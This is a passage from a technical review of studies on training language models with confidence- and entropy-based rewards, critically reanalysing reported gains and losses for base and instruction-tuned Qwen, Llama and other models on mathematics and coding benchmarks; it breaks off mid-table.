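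The scores make it unlikely that Zhang and colleagues loaded the "-Base" versions and shortened the names. Before any RLIF, their Qwen3-4B solved 50.0% of the AIME 2025 problems and their Qwen3-1.7B solved 26.9%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports 9.8% on the same exam for a base Qwen3-4B, and 22.9% after reinforcement learning.

The scores do fit the tuned models in thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before answering. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this mode is the default. It gives the following results for the tuned models, shown here next to the starting scores from the RLIF study:

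| Setting | 1.7B, MATH500 | 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 4B, MATH500 | 4B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF study, before training | 58.7 | 26.9 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| Tuned model, thinking mode | 93.4 | 36.8 | 97.0 | 65.6 |
| Tuned model, non-thinking mode | 73.0 | 9.8 | 84.8 | 19.1 |

The limits on response length explain why the model in the first row fails on 41% of MATH500 even though it can solve half of AIME, a very hard competition. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B in thinking mode averages about 5,100 tokens per response on MATH and 17,800 on AIME 2025. The 3,072-token limit on MATH500 would therefore stop many responses before they reached an answer, while the 20,480-token limit on AIME would stop far fewer. In non-thinking mode, responses on MATH average only about 1,300 tokens, so the MATH500 limit would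 have cut off far fewer of them.

The long sample responses are also consistent with this. In one, Qwen3-1.7B finds the correct value of a product of sines after about 2,900 tokens, then begins to check it by another approach and reaches the token limit. Both Qwen3 models also use transitional words more than seven times as often as Qwen2.5-3B. This is weaker evidence than the AIME scores because Qwen's pretraining data included synthetic reasoning text, and a base model could have learned some of these habits from it.

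So two of the four "base" models were very probably tuned models. Zhang and colleagues don't identify the exact versions, but the model cards and AIME scores support this inference. Qwen changed its naming between the two series, which could explain the error.

If the inference is correct, the study's main conclusion needs changing, because two base models gained and three tuned models had mixed results, rather than four base models gaining and one tuned model losing. Both Qwen3 models improved on GSM8K with every reward, and on MATH500 they improved at step 20 in five runs out of six, so tuning wouldn't rule out a gain. A gain more likely requires a correctable problem in the model's output, such as responses that run past the length limit.

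The size of the Qwen3 gains supports this reading. With token entropy, the best MATH500 scores were 74.8% for the 1.7B model and 79.8% for the 4B model. Without RLIF, the tuned models score 73.0% and 84.8% in non-thinking mode, according to Qwen. The tests used different sampling settings and length limits, so small differences mean little. Still, turning off thinking mode might have improved MATH500 scores as much as the training did.

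The same training appears to have done harm on AIME, where long responses had room to finish. Qwen3-4B trained with token entropy rose from 50.0% to 61.5% at step 20, then fell to 30.8% at step 80, while its MATH500 score remained almost 20 points above the start. All of the AIME scores are multiples of 1/26, so the test evidently had 26 problems, although the two exams together have 30. Qwen3-4B therefore went from 13 correct answers at the start to 8 at the end, which suggests harm but is not much more than one standard error on a test this small. Many of the other AIME changes amount to a single problem. For example, Qwen2.5-3B and its Instruct version both went from zero correct answers to one under self-certainty.

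### Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B

The mathematics model is the exception to the usual rise and fall. It improved under all three rewards and was still far above its starting scores at step 80:

| Test | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| MATH500 | Log-probability | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
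| MATH500 | Token entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | Self-certainty | 26.5 | 74.2 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K | Log-probability | 26.5 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | Token entropy | 26.5 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 83.0 |

There are no AIME scores because its responses exceeded the model's maximum length.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to mathematical knowledge. They argue that a model with extensive mathematical training can reason well with fewer transitional words, so growing confidence doesn't harm it. They didn't test this explanation. They left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B out of their word counts, and they ran no experiment that varied how much mathematics a model knows while holding the rest constant.

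The starting scores suggest that much of the improvement had little to do with mathematical knowledge. The untrained model scored half as high on the easy problems of GSM8K as on the competition problems of MATH500, so something other than arithmetic must have been going wrong, and 20 updates fixed most of it. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar jump in a general base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they trained it with self-certainty, its GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, it had been producing repetitive text.

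The mathematics model's knowledge might explain why its scores didn't fall after step 20. Between steps 20 and 80, training with self-certainty as the reward raised its MATH500 score by 4.0 points and lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 12.9. He and colleagues' theory predicts that making a model more confident in its preferred answers does less harm when those answers are usually right.

Another possible explanation is familiarity with the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 40% of each question. The model still answered 10.4% of MATH-500 correctly, compared with 48.8% when given the full questions. It answered none of the truncated questions correctly on AIME 2025, a newer test. If a model has memorized some of the answers, its confidence in them would be justified. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hidden Costs and Measurement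 Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* finds similar signs of it in Qwen3 models, whose scores declined under self-certainty training.

Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B declines later than the others. With token entropy, its MATH500 score had already dropped 2.8 points between steps 60 and 80. That drop is within the noise for a single comparison, and none of the runs went past step 80.

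## Other trials on tuned models: losses after reinforcement learning, and reported gains

Zhang and colleagues set out to train only one instruction-tuned model, so the case against confidence rewards for tuned models depends heavily on results from other tuned models. Three other teams ran relevant trials in 2025, and their results disagree. A model that had already been through reinforcement learning lost about five points on average. Instruction-tuned models scored about the same after training in some trials and gained several points in others. A reward that only checks the answer format also produces about half of the largest set of reported gains, but some of the remaining gains are harder to dismiss.

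### One problem and ten updates

Gao and colleagues report the clearest drop in scores. They trained on a single problem for ten updates with a direct entropy loss, using a batch size of 64, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a sampling temperature of 0.5. Any temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely to be picked.

In Gao and colleagues' example problem, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the model has to find the speed that gives a certain pressure. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, but the exact value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The loss doesn't use the answer, so this error can't affect training directly. It could have affected the choice of problem, though, because they selected for varying accuracy, and some of the variation here may only have been rounding.

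The method did very well on a base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 29.2% to 51.1% on an average of six tests: four in mathematics, one of logic puzzles and one of programming. OpenReasoner-Zero-7B, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning on 129,000 problems, has the same average. For other models, Gao and colleagues give these averages in their discussion:

| Model | Before | After |
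|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 29.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (RL-trained) | 44.1 | 39.1 |

SimpleRL-Zoo had already been trained for 4,000 steps by reinforcement learning with labelled rewards. The model listed as Llama-3.1-8B may not be the base version, as its name suggests, because 23.6% would be surprisingly high for that version. Agarwal and colleagues measured an average of only 19.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a similar set of tests.

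These averages don't match the individual scores published beside them. The mean of the four mathematics scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 51.0% before training and 51.6% after, so the gain is 0.6 points instead of 1.4. The printed averages would fit if they included a fifth, harder test that Gao and colleagues later removed from the table. In their table of all six current tests, the Instruct model falls slightly, from 50.3% to 49.8%. Because the direction of the change depends on which tests are counted, the model's performance is best described as unchanged.

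SimpleRL-Zoo's average score fell whether taken over all six tests (from 49.3% to 44.5%) or only the four in mathematics (from 50.6% to 44.7%). Its score fell on each of those four, including a drop from 55.3% to 45.9% on AMC23, a set of problems from the contest that students take before the AIME.

Gao and colleagues also trained on many problems instead of one. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on all four mathematics tests by 1.5 to 3.5 points. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B still showed a large gain, though a smaller one than with a single problem. The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models is therefore sharper with many problems, and this setting is also closer to the one Zhang and colleagues used.

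### Entropy minimization before and after reinforcement learning

If entropy minimization hurts a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, the order of the two should matter. Gao and colleagues tried both orders, repeating the experiment with 16 different seeds for the random choices in training, which shows how much the result depends on luck. The average score on four mathematics tests fell steadily during the second stage when that stage was entropy minimization, and rose when it was reinforcement learning.

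They conclude that entropy minimization worsens distortions that reinforcement learning has already introduced, and locks the model into narrow, overconfident responses. They also recommend doing entropy minimization before reinforcement learning. The rising curve only weakly supports that advice, since training with correct answers usually raises scores whatever came before it. Showing that the earlier stage helps would require comparing the final score with that of reinforcement learning alone, and that comparison isn't in either curve.

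The loss that raises a base model's scores for about ten steps lowered an RL-trained model's scores from the start. This fits the idea that a model with low starting entropy gains nothing from lowering it further, since reinforcement learning with labelled rewards often lowers entropy. However, that training also teaches a model to finish its responses and mark its answers properly. If the early gain in base models comes from learning to do these things, an RL-trained model would not get that gain, whatever its entropy.

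The experiment also provides little evidence about instruction tuning itself. Only SimpleRL-Zoo clearly got worse in the single-problem trial, and it had been trained directly from a base model with labelled rewards, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been tuned to follow requests. With only one model of each kind, the difference could come from the training methods or from the particular models.

### The peak near step ten

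In the runs on a single problem, the average score on four mathematics tests peaked around step ten and then declined, while the entropy loss kept falling. Gao and colleagues call this overconfidence. Elsewhere they write that performance keeps improving after the loss levels off, which contradicts this curve. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Qwen2.5-3B, using a different loss, model and amount of data. Because the single-problem runs never used new questions, running out of them can't explain why the gain ended.

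The choice of ten steps relied on test scores. The loss needs no labels, but anyone using the method on a new kind of task would need some correct answers to choose the number of training steps.

Results also depend heavily on the random seed. With identical settings, average scores differed by as much as a factor of two between seeds. Higher sampling temperatures during training gave better average results, but Gao and colleagues preferred 0.5 for their main results because the greater spread there produced higher peaks. They report peak scores for the different models. If that includes picking the best of 16 seeds, and the results are roughly normally distributed, the best one will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean even when training has no effect. With a standard deviation of one point, this would create an apparent gain of 1.8 points, more than the Instruct model gained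 on any of the averages above.

Picking the peak makes the loss for SimpleRL-Zoo more convincing, because it favours a gain and the model still lost about five points.

### What the skew of the logits can explain

Gao and colleagues propose an explanation for why entropy minimization and reinforcement learning behave differently. They generated responses to 20 problems, pooled all the logits from each model and measured how skewed the distribution was. Positive skewness means a long tail of high values. Entropy minimization increased the skewness and reinforcement learning reduced it. They argue that a longer tail of high values helps the model by giving it more high-probability paths to choose from, and that shortening the tail is harmful.

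This measure doesn't track confidence well. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves skewness unchanged but can lower entropy a lot. For example, the logits 2, 0 and 0 have a skewness of 0.71 and give an entropy of 0.67 nats. Doubling them lowers the entropy to 0.18 nats, while the skewness stays at 0.71. Adding a positive constant to every logit, which literally shifts them to the right, doesn't change the probabilities.

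Pooling the logits also means that the skewness mostly describes tokens the model would never pick. At every position, Qwen2.5 has a logit for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the few it might choose contribute almost nothing to the total. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with entropy minimization, since lower entropy normally means fewer realistic candidates, not more.

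In their own data, skewness fell from 1.54 to 1.47 when reinforcement learning followed entropy minimization. That fall should have been harmful, yet reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores. The change in skewness may be a real side effect of the two methods, but it doesn't explain which models gain.

The team also found that after entropy minimization, the model's average score fell as the sampling temperature at test time rose, whereas RL-trained models often did better at higher temperatures. Comparisons between methods can therefore depend on the test temperature.

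The version of this work at the ICML machine-learning conference, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), adds a 7-billion-parameter model that the team pretrained from scratch on data cleaned of test problems. This addresses the worry that Qwen models had already seen some of the tests. The abstract reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding and keeps the explanation based on skewness, but no longer claims larger improvements than reinforcement learning. The new model can strengthen the evidence for gains on base models, but it provides no evidence about whether tuned models lose.

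### RENT's gains on instruction-tuned models

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Prabhudesai and colleagues, who trained six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Their method, RENT, uses GRPO with the same token-entropy reward as some of Zhang and colleagues' runs. They report that every model improved on its starting score in all five tests. The tests include mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

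For four of the five tests, they trained on the test questions themselves. They describe this as test-time adaptation, meaning that a model adapts to the questions in front of it without seeing the answers. That is a legitimate use, but it doesn't show that the model would do better on new questions. Only GSM8K had a separate training set. They also trained each model with a reward that checked only whether the response followed the requested answer format. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

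| Test | Training questions | Before | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | The 30 test questions | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| AMC | The 83 test questions | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| GPQA | The 448 test questions | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| MATH500 | The 500 test questions | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| GSM8K | About 7,473 separate questions | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 |

The average gain on GSM8K comes mostly from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which rose from 38.1% to 49.2%. The other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points. High starting scores left some of them little room to improve, but don't fully explain the small gains. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 74.5% and gained only 0.3 points on GSM8K, although it gained 4.9 on MATH500 after training on the test questions.

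Format accounts for a good part of the rest. Across all 30 combinations of model and test, RENT raised scores by an average of 5.7 points, and the format reward raised them by 2.8. The format reward therefore produced about half as much improvement as RENT, even though it ignores both correctness and confidence. RENT might teach the format as well as something else, so the two gains needn't add up exactly. The problem is clearest on GPQA, where five of the six models started below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. They must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, or chosen wrong options more often than chance.

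Very low starting scores account for little of the total gain. Three of the 30 combinations started below 5%, and together they contributed about 6% of it. Prabhudesai and colleagues write in their discussion that the mathematics models started at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, but their table shows those models starting at 74.4% and 83.4% on MATH500. The remark probably describes an earlier evaluation. If so, most of the apparent gain for these models disappeared once their starting scores were measured better.

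The RENT paper is also somewhat unclear about which tokens matter. RENT rewards low entropy averaged over the whole response. In a separate analysis, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence near the end of the response correlated most strongly with accuracy, and confidence near the beginning much less. Their introduction credits the tokens of the final answer, but the analysis found a low correlation for those tokens alone. The signal seems to come from the last part of the reasoning, and a model can state a wrong answer very confidently once it has reached it.

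Accuracy and confidence also rise together in the training plots for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500. This shows that confidence hadn't yet become harmful in those runs. It is weaker evidence that confidence caused the improvement, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

### Six results for the same tuned model

The best control in the RENT study is a set of runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different rewards. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested their own version of majority voting, a random reward of 0 or 1, and the published code for Intuitor, the self-certainty method. Zhao and colleagues, who created Intuitor, say it matches GRPO with labelled rewards in mathematics and generalizes better to code. Their results on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B come from base models, so the run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a useful test of whether self-certainty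 can help a tuned model.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
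| Token entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Random rewards gave the same average as the format reward, 2.6 points above the untrained model. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that updates from correct responses help while those from incorrect responses cancel out. But a random reward is as likely to go to a wrong response as to a right one, so the basic policy-gradient update averages to zero. Clipping might give the update a direction, since it can change entropy whatever the reward is. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score would also produce a gain, because a score that varies randomly will sometimes be above its starting value. Prabhudesai and colleagues state no stopping rule, so this explanation remains possible.

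Whatever the cause, random rewards are a fairer comparison than the untrained model. RENT beats random rewards by 4.9 points on average, and self-certainty beats them by 2.7. Nearly half of RENT's advantage comes from AIME, where it leads by 11.4 points, or between three and four of the 30 problems it trained on. On GSM8K, RENT leads by only 0.1 points.

Self-certainty did better on GSM8K, scoring 2.3 points above the untrained model and 1.9 above random rewards. Because GSM8K's training and test questions are separate, this is the cleanest positive result for a confidence reward on an instruction-tuned model. However, the 2.3-point gain is only about 30 more correct answers out of 1,319 and comes from a single training run, so it needs repeating. It also contrasts with the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned model had already lost 3.9 points on GSM8K at the first check.

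### Coding, mathematics in Llama, and personal values

Agarwal and colleagues avoided RENT's main weakness by training on large sets of separate questions. For programming, the tuned model they used was Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on written examples of reasoning. They trained it on 25,000 problems and tested it on LeetCode (180 problems) and LiveCodeBench (511). They compared their label-free methods with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

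| Training | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 18.4 |
| Direct entropy loss | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Log-probability reward | 31.1 | 21.7 |
| Token-entropy reward | 29.5 | 24.5 |
| GRPO with labelled rewards | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| RLOO with labelled rewards | 28.3 | 26.7 |

The starting scores probably belong to Eurus-2-7B-SFT, although their row is named after Qwen2.5-7B. A starting score of 26.1% on LeetCode would make little sense without additional training on code, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a tuned relative of the same mathematics model, scored only 0.6%. If the label were right, some of the gain would come from the earlier tuning instead of the entropy reward.

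The best-supported improvement is the token-entropy reward's 6.1-point gain on LiveCodeBench, which is about 2.4 standard errors by the same rough formula as before. On LeetCode, the entropy methods all differ from the untrained model by about one standard error or less. In their abstract, Agarwal and colleagues describe their label-free reinforcement learning as comparable to or better than GRPO and RLOO. For code, this fairly describes the averages, although both labelled methods scored higher on LiveCodeBench.

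This shows that a tuned model can gain from an entropy reward on questions it hasn't trained on. But Eurus-2-7B-SFT had learned only from written examples, many of them about mathematics and general reasoning. It wasn't a polished assistant like Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and its low programming scores left a lot of room for improvement.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained much less. After training on 35,000 mathematics problems, it had these scores:

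| Training | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| Direct entropy loss | 42.2 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| Token-entropy reward | 41.0 | 18.1 | 5.6 | 19.1 | 15.6 |
| Log-probability reward | 41.6 | 18.1 | 7.8 | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| RLOO with labelled rewards | 52.0 | 25.3 | 3.3 | 26.8 | 20.7 |

With the log-probability reward, the average rose by less than one point, and it would have fallen without the gains on a handful of AIME problems. All three entropy methods lowered the score on Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics problems, by 3.3 to 4.0 points. Each drop is about one standard error, so the results are best read as no clear change. RLOO raised the MATH500 score by 11.4 points on the same training data, so the model could still learn from these problems when it had correct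 answers.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some reasoning behaviors that Qwen models have, so its confidence is a poor predictor of correctness. That would explain Llama's small gains without appealing to its entropy.

For the task about personal values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to predict which statements a particular person would agree with. Its accuracy on 5,400 questions was 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after. Training barely changed accuracy, even though the model's confidence shouldn't be a good guide to a stranger's opinions.

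Agarwal and colleagues used accuracy on a validation set to decide when to stop training, so the absence of a loss should be interpreted cautiously. If accuracy starts falling early, this rule selects a checkpoint from before most of the damage, which can make a harmful method look neutral. The rule can't explain a real gain on separate test questions, however. It also requires correct answers for the validation set, so the full procedure still needs labels.

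They report stopping the reinforcement-learning methods after 100 updates of 512 problems each, or 51,200 problems in total. Zhang and colleagues' base model peaked at the check after 2,560 problems. So these gains are not generally limited to about 20 updates.

### The same models with different starting scores

A reported gain depends on the starting score as much as on the final one. The three teams tested some of the same untrained models on MATH500 and got different results:

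| Untrained model | Gao and colleagues | Prabhudesai and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0 | not tested | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | not tested | 83.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | not tested | 49.6 | 40.6 |

Prompts, sampling temperatures and the program that extracts the final answer could all cause such differences. The two starting scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differ by 9.0 points, more than RENT's 5.2-point gain on that model. The labelled training by Agarwal and colleagues brought Llama to 52.0%, only 2.4 points above the untrained model in the other study. Much of what looked like learning in that training may have been adjustment to a prompt or an answer format.

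The gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct holds up better under this check. RENT raised the model's score to 82.3%, compared with 77.0% for the highest of its three starting scores. Differences between tests of the untrained model can't easily explain that gain, although training on the test questions still limits what the result shows. RENT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to 88.2%, which is 4.8 points above its higher starting score, but the format reward alone reached 87.3%.

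Comparisons with other teams' RL-trained models have a similar weakness. Most of the AMC23 scores published by Gao and colleagues are consistent with averages over eight runs of 40 problems. The 62.7% they list for both Prime-Zero-7B and Oat-Zero-7B is not, but it matches 52 correct answers out of 83, the size of the AMC set in the other two studies. These two scores were probably copied from earlier work on a different set of problems, so they are weak evidence that ten updates rival full reinforcement learning.

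### Differences that could explain the disagreement

The trials on tuned models differ in almost every part of the set-up:

| Team and model | Method | Stopping rule | Training questions | Result in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty, GRPO | Published at fixed steps up to 80 | 7,500, separate from the tests | MATH500 −1.5 and GSM8K −3.9 at step 20 |
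| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Direct entropy loss | Ten steps, peak score | One | −0.5 on six tests |
| Gao and colleagues, SimpleRL-Zoo | Direct entropy loss | Ten steps, peak score | One | −4.8 on six tests |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Token entropy, GRPO | None stated | Test questions, except for GSM8K | MATH500 +6.1, GSM8K +0.5 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Self-certainty, GRPO | None stated | Test questions, except for GSM8K | MATH500 +2.1, GSM8K +2.3 |
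| Agarwal and colleagues, Eurus-2-7B-SFT | Token entropy, RLOO-style | Validation accuracy | 25,000, separate | LeetCode +3.4, LiveCodeBench +6.1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Token entropy, RLOO-style | Validation accuracy | 35,000, separate | MATH500 +0.4, Minerva Math −3.3 |

Stopping training early can yield a result near zero where longer training would have shown a loss. It is less likely to explain the larger gains, unless the score rises briefly before falling. The score of Zhang and colleagues' Instruct model may have risen this way before their first check, and another team might have stopped training at that point.

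Training on the test questions probably explains more of RENT's success. It also kept the question sets small (30 for AIME and 83 for AMC), and He and colleagues later found that label-free training was most stable on sets of 128 or fewer. Gao and colleagues' single-problem and many-problem runs suggest a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, both comparisons varied more than the number of questions, and self-certainty's gain on GSM8K came with thousands of different questions.

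Decoding is a less obvious difference. Zhang and colleagues always took the most probable token, whereas Prabhudesai and colleagues list a validation temperature of 0.8 and averaged over several samples. Sharpening can raise a sampled score without changing the greedy score, so some of RENT's gain could come from fewer sampling errors, which Zhang and colleagues' tests could not detect. Testing the models before and after RENT training with both kinds of decoding would show how much of the gain comes from this.

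The learning rate may matter too, since a low one could keep a model near the start of the curve for longer. RENT used $10^{-6}$, but Zhang and colleagues didn't publish their rate, so the two can't be compared. The penalty for drifting from the original model can't explain the disagreement in this way, because Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose models gained, gave it a weight of only 0.001, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.005. Model size doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, since Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained on MATH500 and is smaller than the model that lost.

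Low starting entropy could contribute to all of these results, but none of the trials isolates its effect. SimpleRL-Zoo and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differ in their training history and their remaining faults. The tuned models that gained may have started with more entropy than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, or with more errors that a confidence reward could fix.

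## The test of the low-entropy explanation: blending base and tuned weights

Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of starting entropy by averaging the weights of a base model and its tuned version in different proportions to create several models with different entropies. As they had predicted, training improved all but the two models with the least entropy. But blending changes much more than entropy, and the experiment is too small to show which change mattered.

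### The argument and its missing premise

The low-entropy explanation rests on three premises:

1. Confidence rewards improve a model by lowering its policy entropy.
2. A model with less entropy to lose can improve less.
3. Instruction tuning leaves a model with little entropy.

Tuned models should therefore gain little. Zhang and colleagues limit this claim to models of the same family, so it doesn't imply that a Llama model and a Qwen model with equal entropy would gain equally.

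The argument explains the lack of a gain, but not the 14.0 points that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost on MATH500 in 80 steps. That loss requires a fourth premise, that lowering entropy past some point makes answers worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model becomes overconfident, committing to its first idea and no longer looking for mistakes. In their runs with labelled rewards, Jin and colleagues found that a more severe collapse in entropy went with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. But calibration can get worse without any loss of accuracy, because a model's confidence can rise, say from 70% to 99%, while its answers stay the same.

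The fourth premise can be tested. If harm begins below a certain entropy, the base model should start losing accuracy when training lowers its entropy to that level. Zhang and colleagues plot entropy during training, but they don't compare the base model's entropy at its peak score with the tuned model's starting entropy. If these two values were close, a single threshold could explain both which models gain and when the gains stop. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would still be an exception, since its scores kept rising under the same rewards.

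### Six models with different starting entropies

Each blended model is a weighted average of the two sets of parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}+(1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

The merge ratio $r$ is the share of the tuned model. For example, if a parameter is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the tuned one, its value at $r=0.15$ is 0.215. Zhang and colleagues trained the blends with self-certainty as the reward and describe these results:

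| Merge ratio | Starting entropy (nats) | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.812 | Gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 (instruct model) | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

They don't name the pair of models, but it is almost certainly Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the only such pair in the study.

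Entropy falls unevenly as the ratio rises. It is slightly higher at 0.05 than in the base model, and about half of the total drop comes between 0.10 and 0.15. At 0.20, the blend has lost 86% of the entropy that separates the base model from the tuned one.

The gain disappears between entropies of 0.489 and 0.436 nats. The 0.32-nat drop from the base model to the 0.15 blend did not remove the gain, but a further drop of 0.05 nats apparently did. This pattern could reflect a threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with gains that shrink in proportion to entropy. Zhang and colleagues write that models with higher entropy improved more, but they show the sizes of the gains only as plotted curves.

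The ordering is also weaker evidence than it looks. If entropy had nothing to do with the gains, the four models that gained would be the four with the highest entropy one time in 15. But the experiment set out to explain the results for the unblended base and tuned models, so only the four blends provide new evidence. One of those blends failed to gain, and by chance it would be the one with the lowest entropy one time in four.

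It isn't clear which tests the scores come from, either. The text describes an average over GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, but the plot's caption lists AIME 2025, MATH500 and GSM8K. On the three tests in the caption, Qwen2.5-3B's average published score rises from 39.1% to 46.6% by step 20, while the Instruct model's falls from 49.9% to 48.1%, and to 42.6% by step 80. The tuned model's result is therefore worse than "little to no" improvement. One extra correct AIME answer raises this average by 1.3 points, so a small gain could appear without any real improvement.

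### What else blending changes

Raising the merge ratio also brings the blend closer to the tuned model in accuracy, knowledge and how reliably it puts its answer in the requested box. Any of these changes could produce the same results. Zhang and colleagues themselves associate the high entropy of base models with weaker instruction-following.

Entropy falls as the share of tuned weights grows, except between the base model and the 0.05 blend, where it rises by 0.016 nats. That rise is far too small to show whether the gain follows entropy or the share of tuned weights.

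Testing more blends between 0.10 and 0.20, with several runs each, would help locate the change. Comparing each blend's gain with its starting accuracy and format compliance would also help. If two blends had similar entropy but different rates of formatting errors, the difference in their gains would help separate the two explanations. But the experiment can't isolate entropy as long as every property depends on the same blending ratio.

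### Changing entropy without changing the weights

Changing the sampling temperature $T$, which divides every logit, is a cleaner test. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.39 nats. At a temperature of 1.85, the probabilities become 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and the entropy rises to 0.81 nats. This increase is close to the difference in entropy between the tuned and base models, but the most likely token doesn't change, so the model's greedy answers, including their formatting, stay the same.

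The experiment would start the tuned model at a temperature high enough to match the base model's entropy of 0.812 nats, and the base model at a temperature low enough to match the tuned model's 0.377. If low entropy prevents a gain, the tuned model should now improve and the base model shouldn't. If the base model improved anyway, its advantage would have to come from something else, such as formatting errors that training can correct. The sampling, reward and update would all need to use the rescaled probabilities, because otherwise the model would learn from responses drawn from a different distribution.

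Even this test would have a weakness, because a higher temperature adds uncertainty everywhere, including where the model was correctly confident, such as on the digits of a simple sum. A tuned model at high temperature would therefore make more errors of this simple kind during training than a base model with the same average entropy, so a failure to improve would be hard to interpret.

Some published experiments come close to this design. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with labelled rewards, averaging over three seeds. Only the clipping limits differed between the runs on each model, and entropy moved as the theory predicted. The same method could show whether keeping entropy high stops a confidence reward from degrading a tuned model, although it controls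 entropy during training, not at the start. Gao and colleagues found that higher training temperatures gave better average results, which fits the low-entropy explanation but doesn't show that a higher temperature would turn a tuned model's loss into a gain.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, varied the temperature of fixed models at test time. They also varied a cut-off $p$, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together have probability $p$. These are their accuracies in percent on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics:

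| Model | $T=1.0$, $p=1.0$ | $T=0.6$, $p=0.9$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 54.0 | 17.0 |
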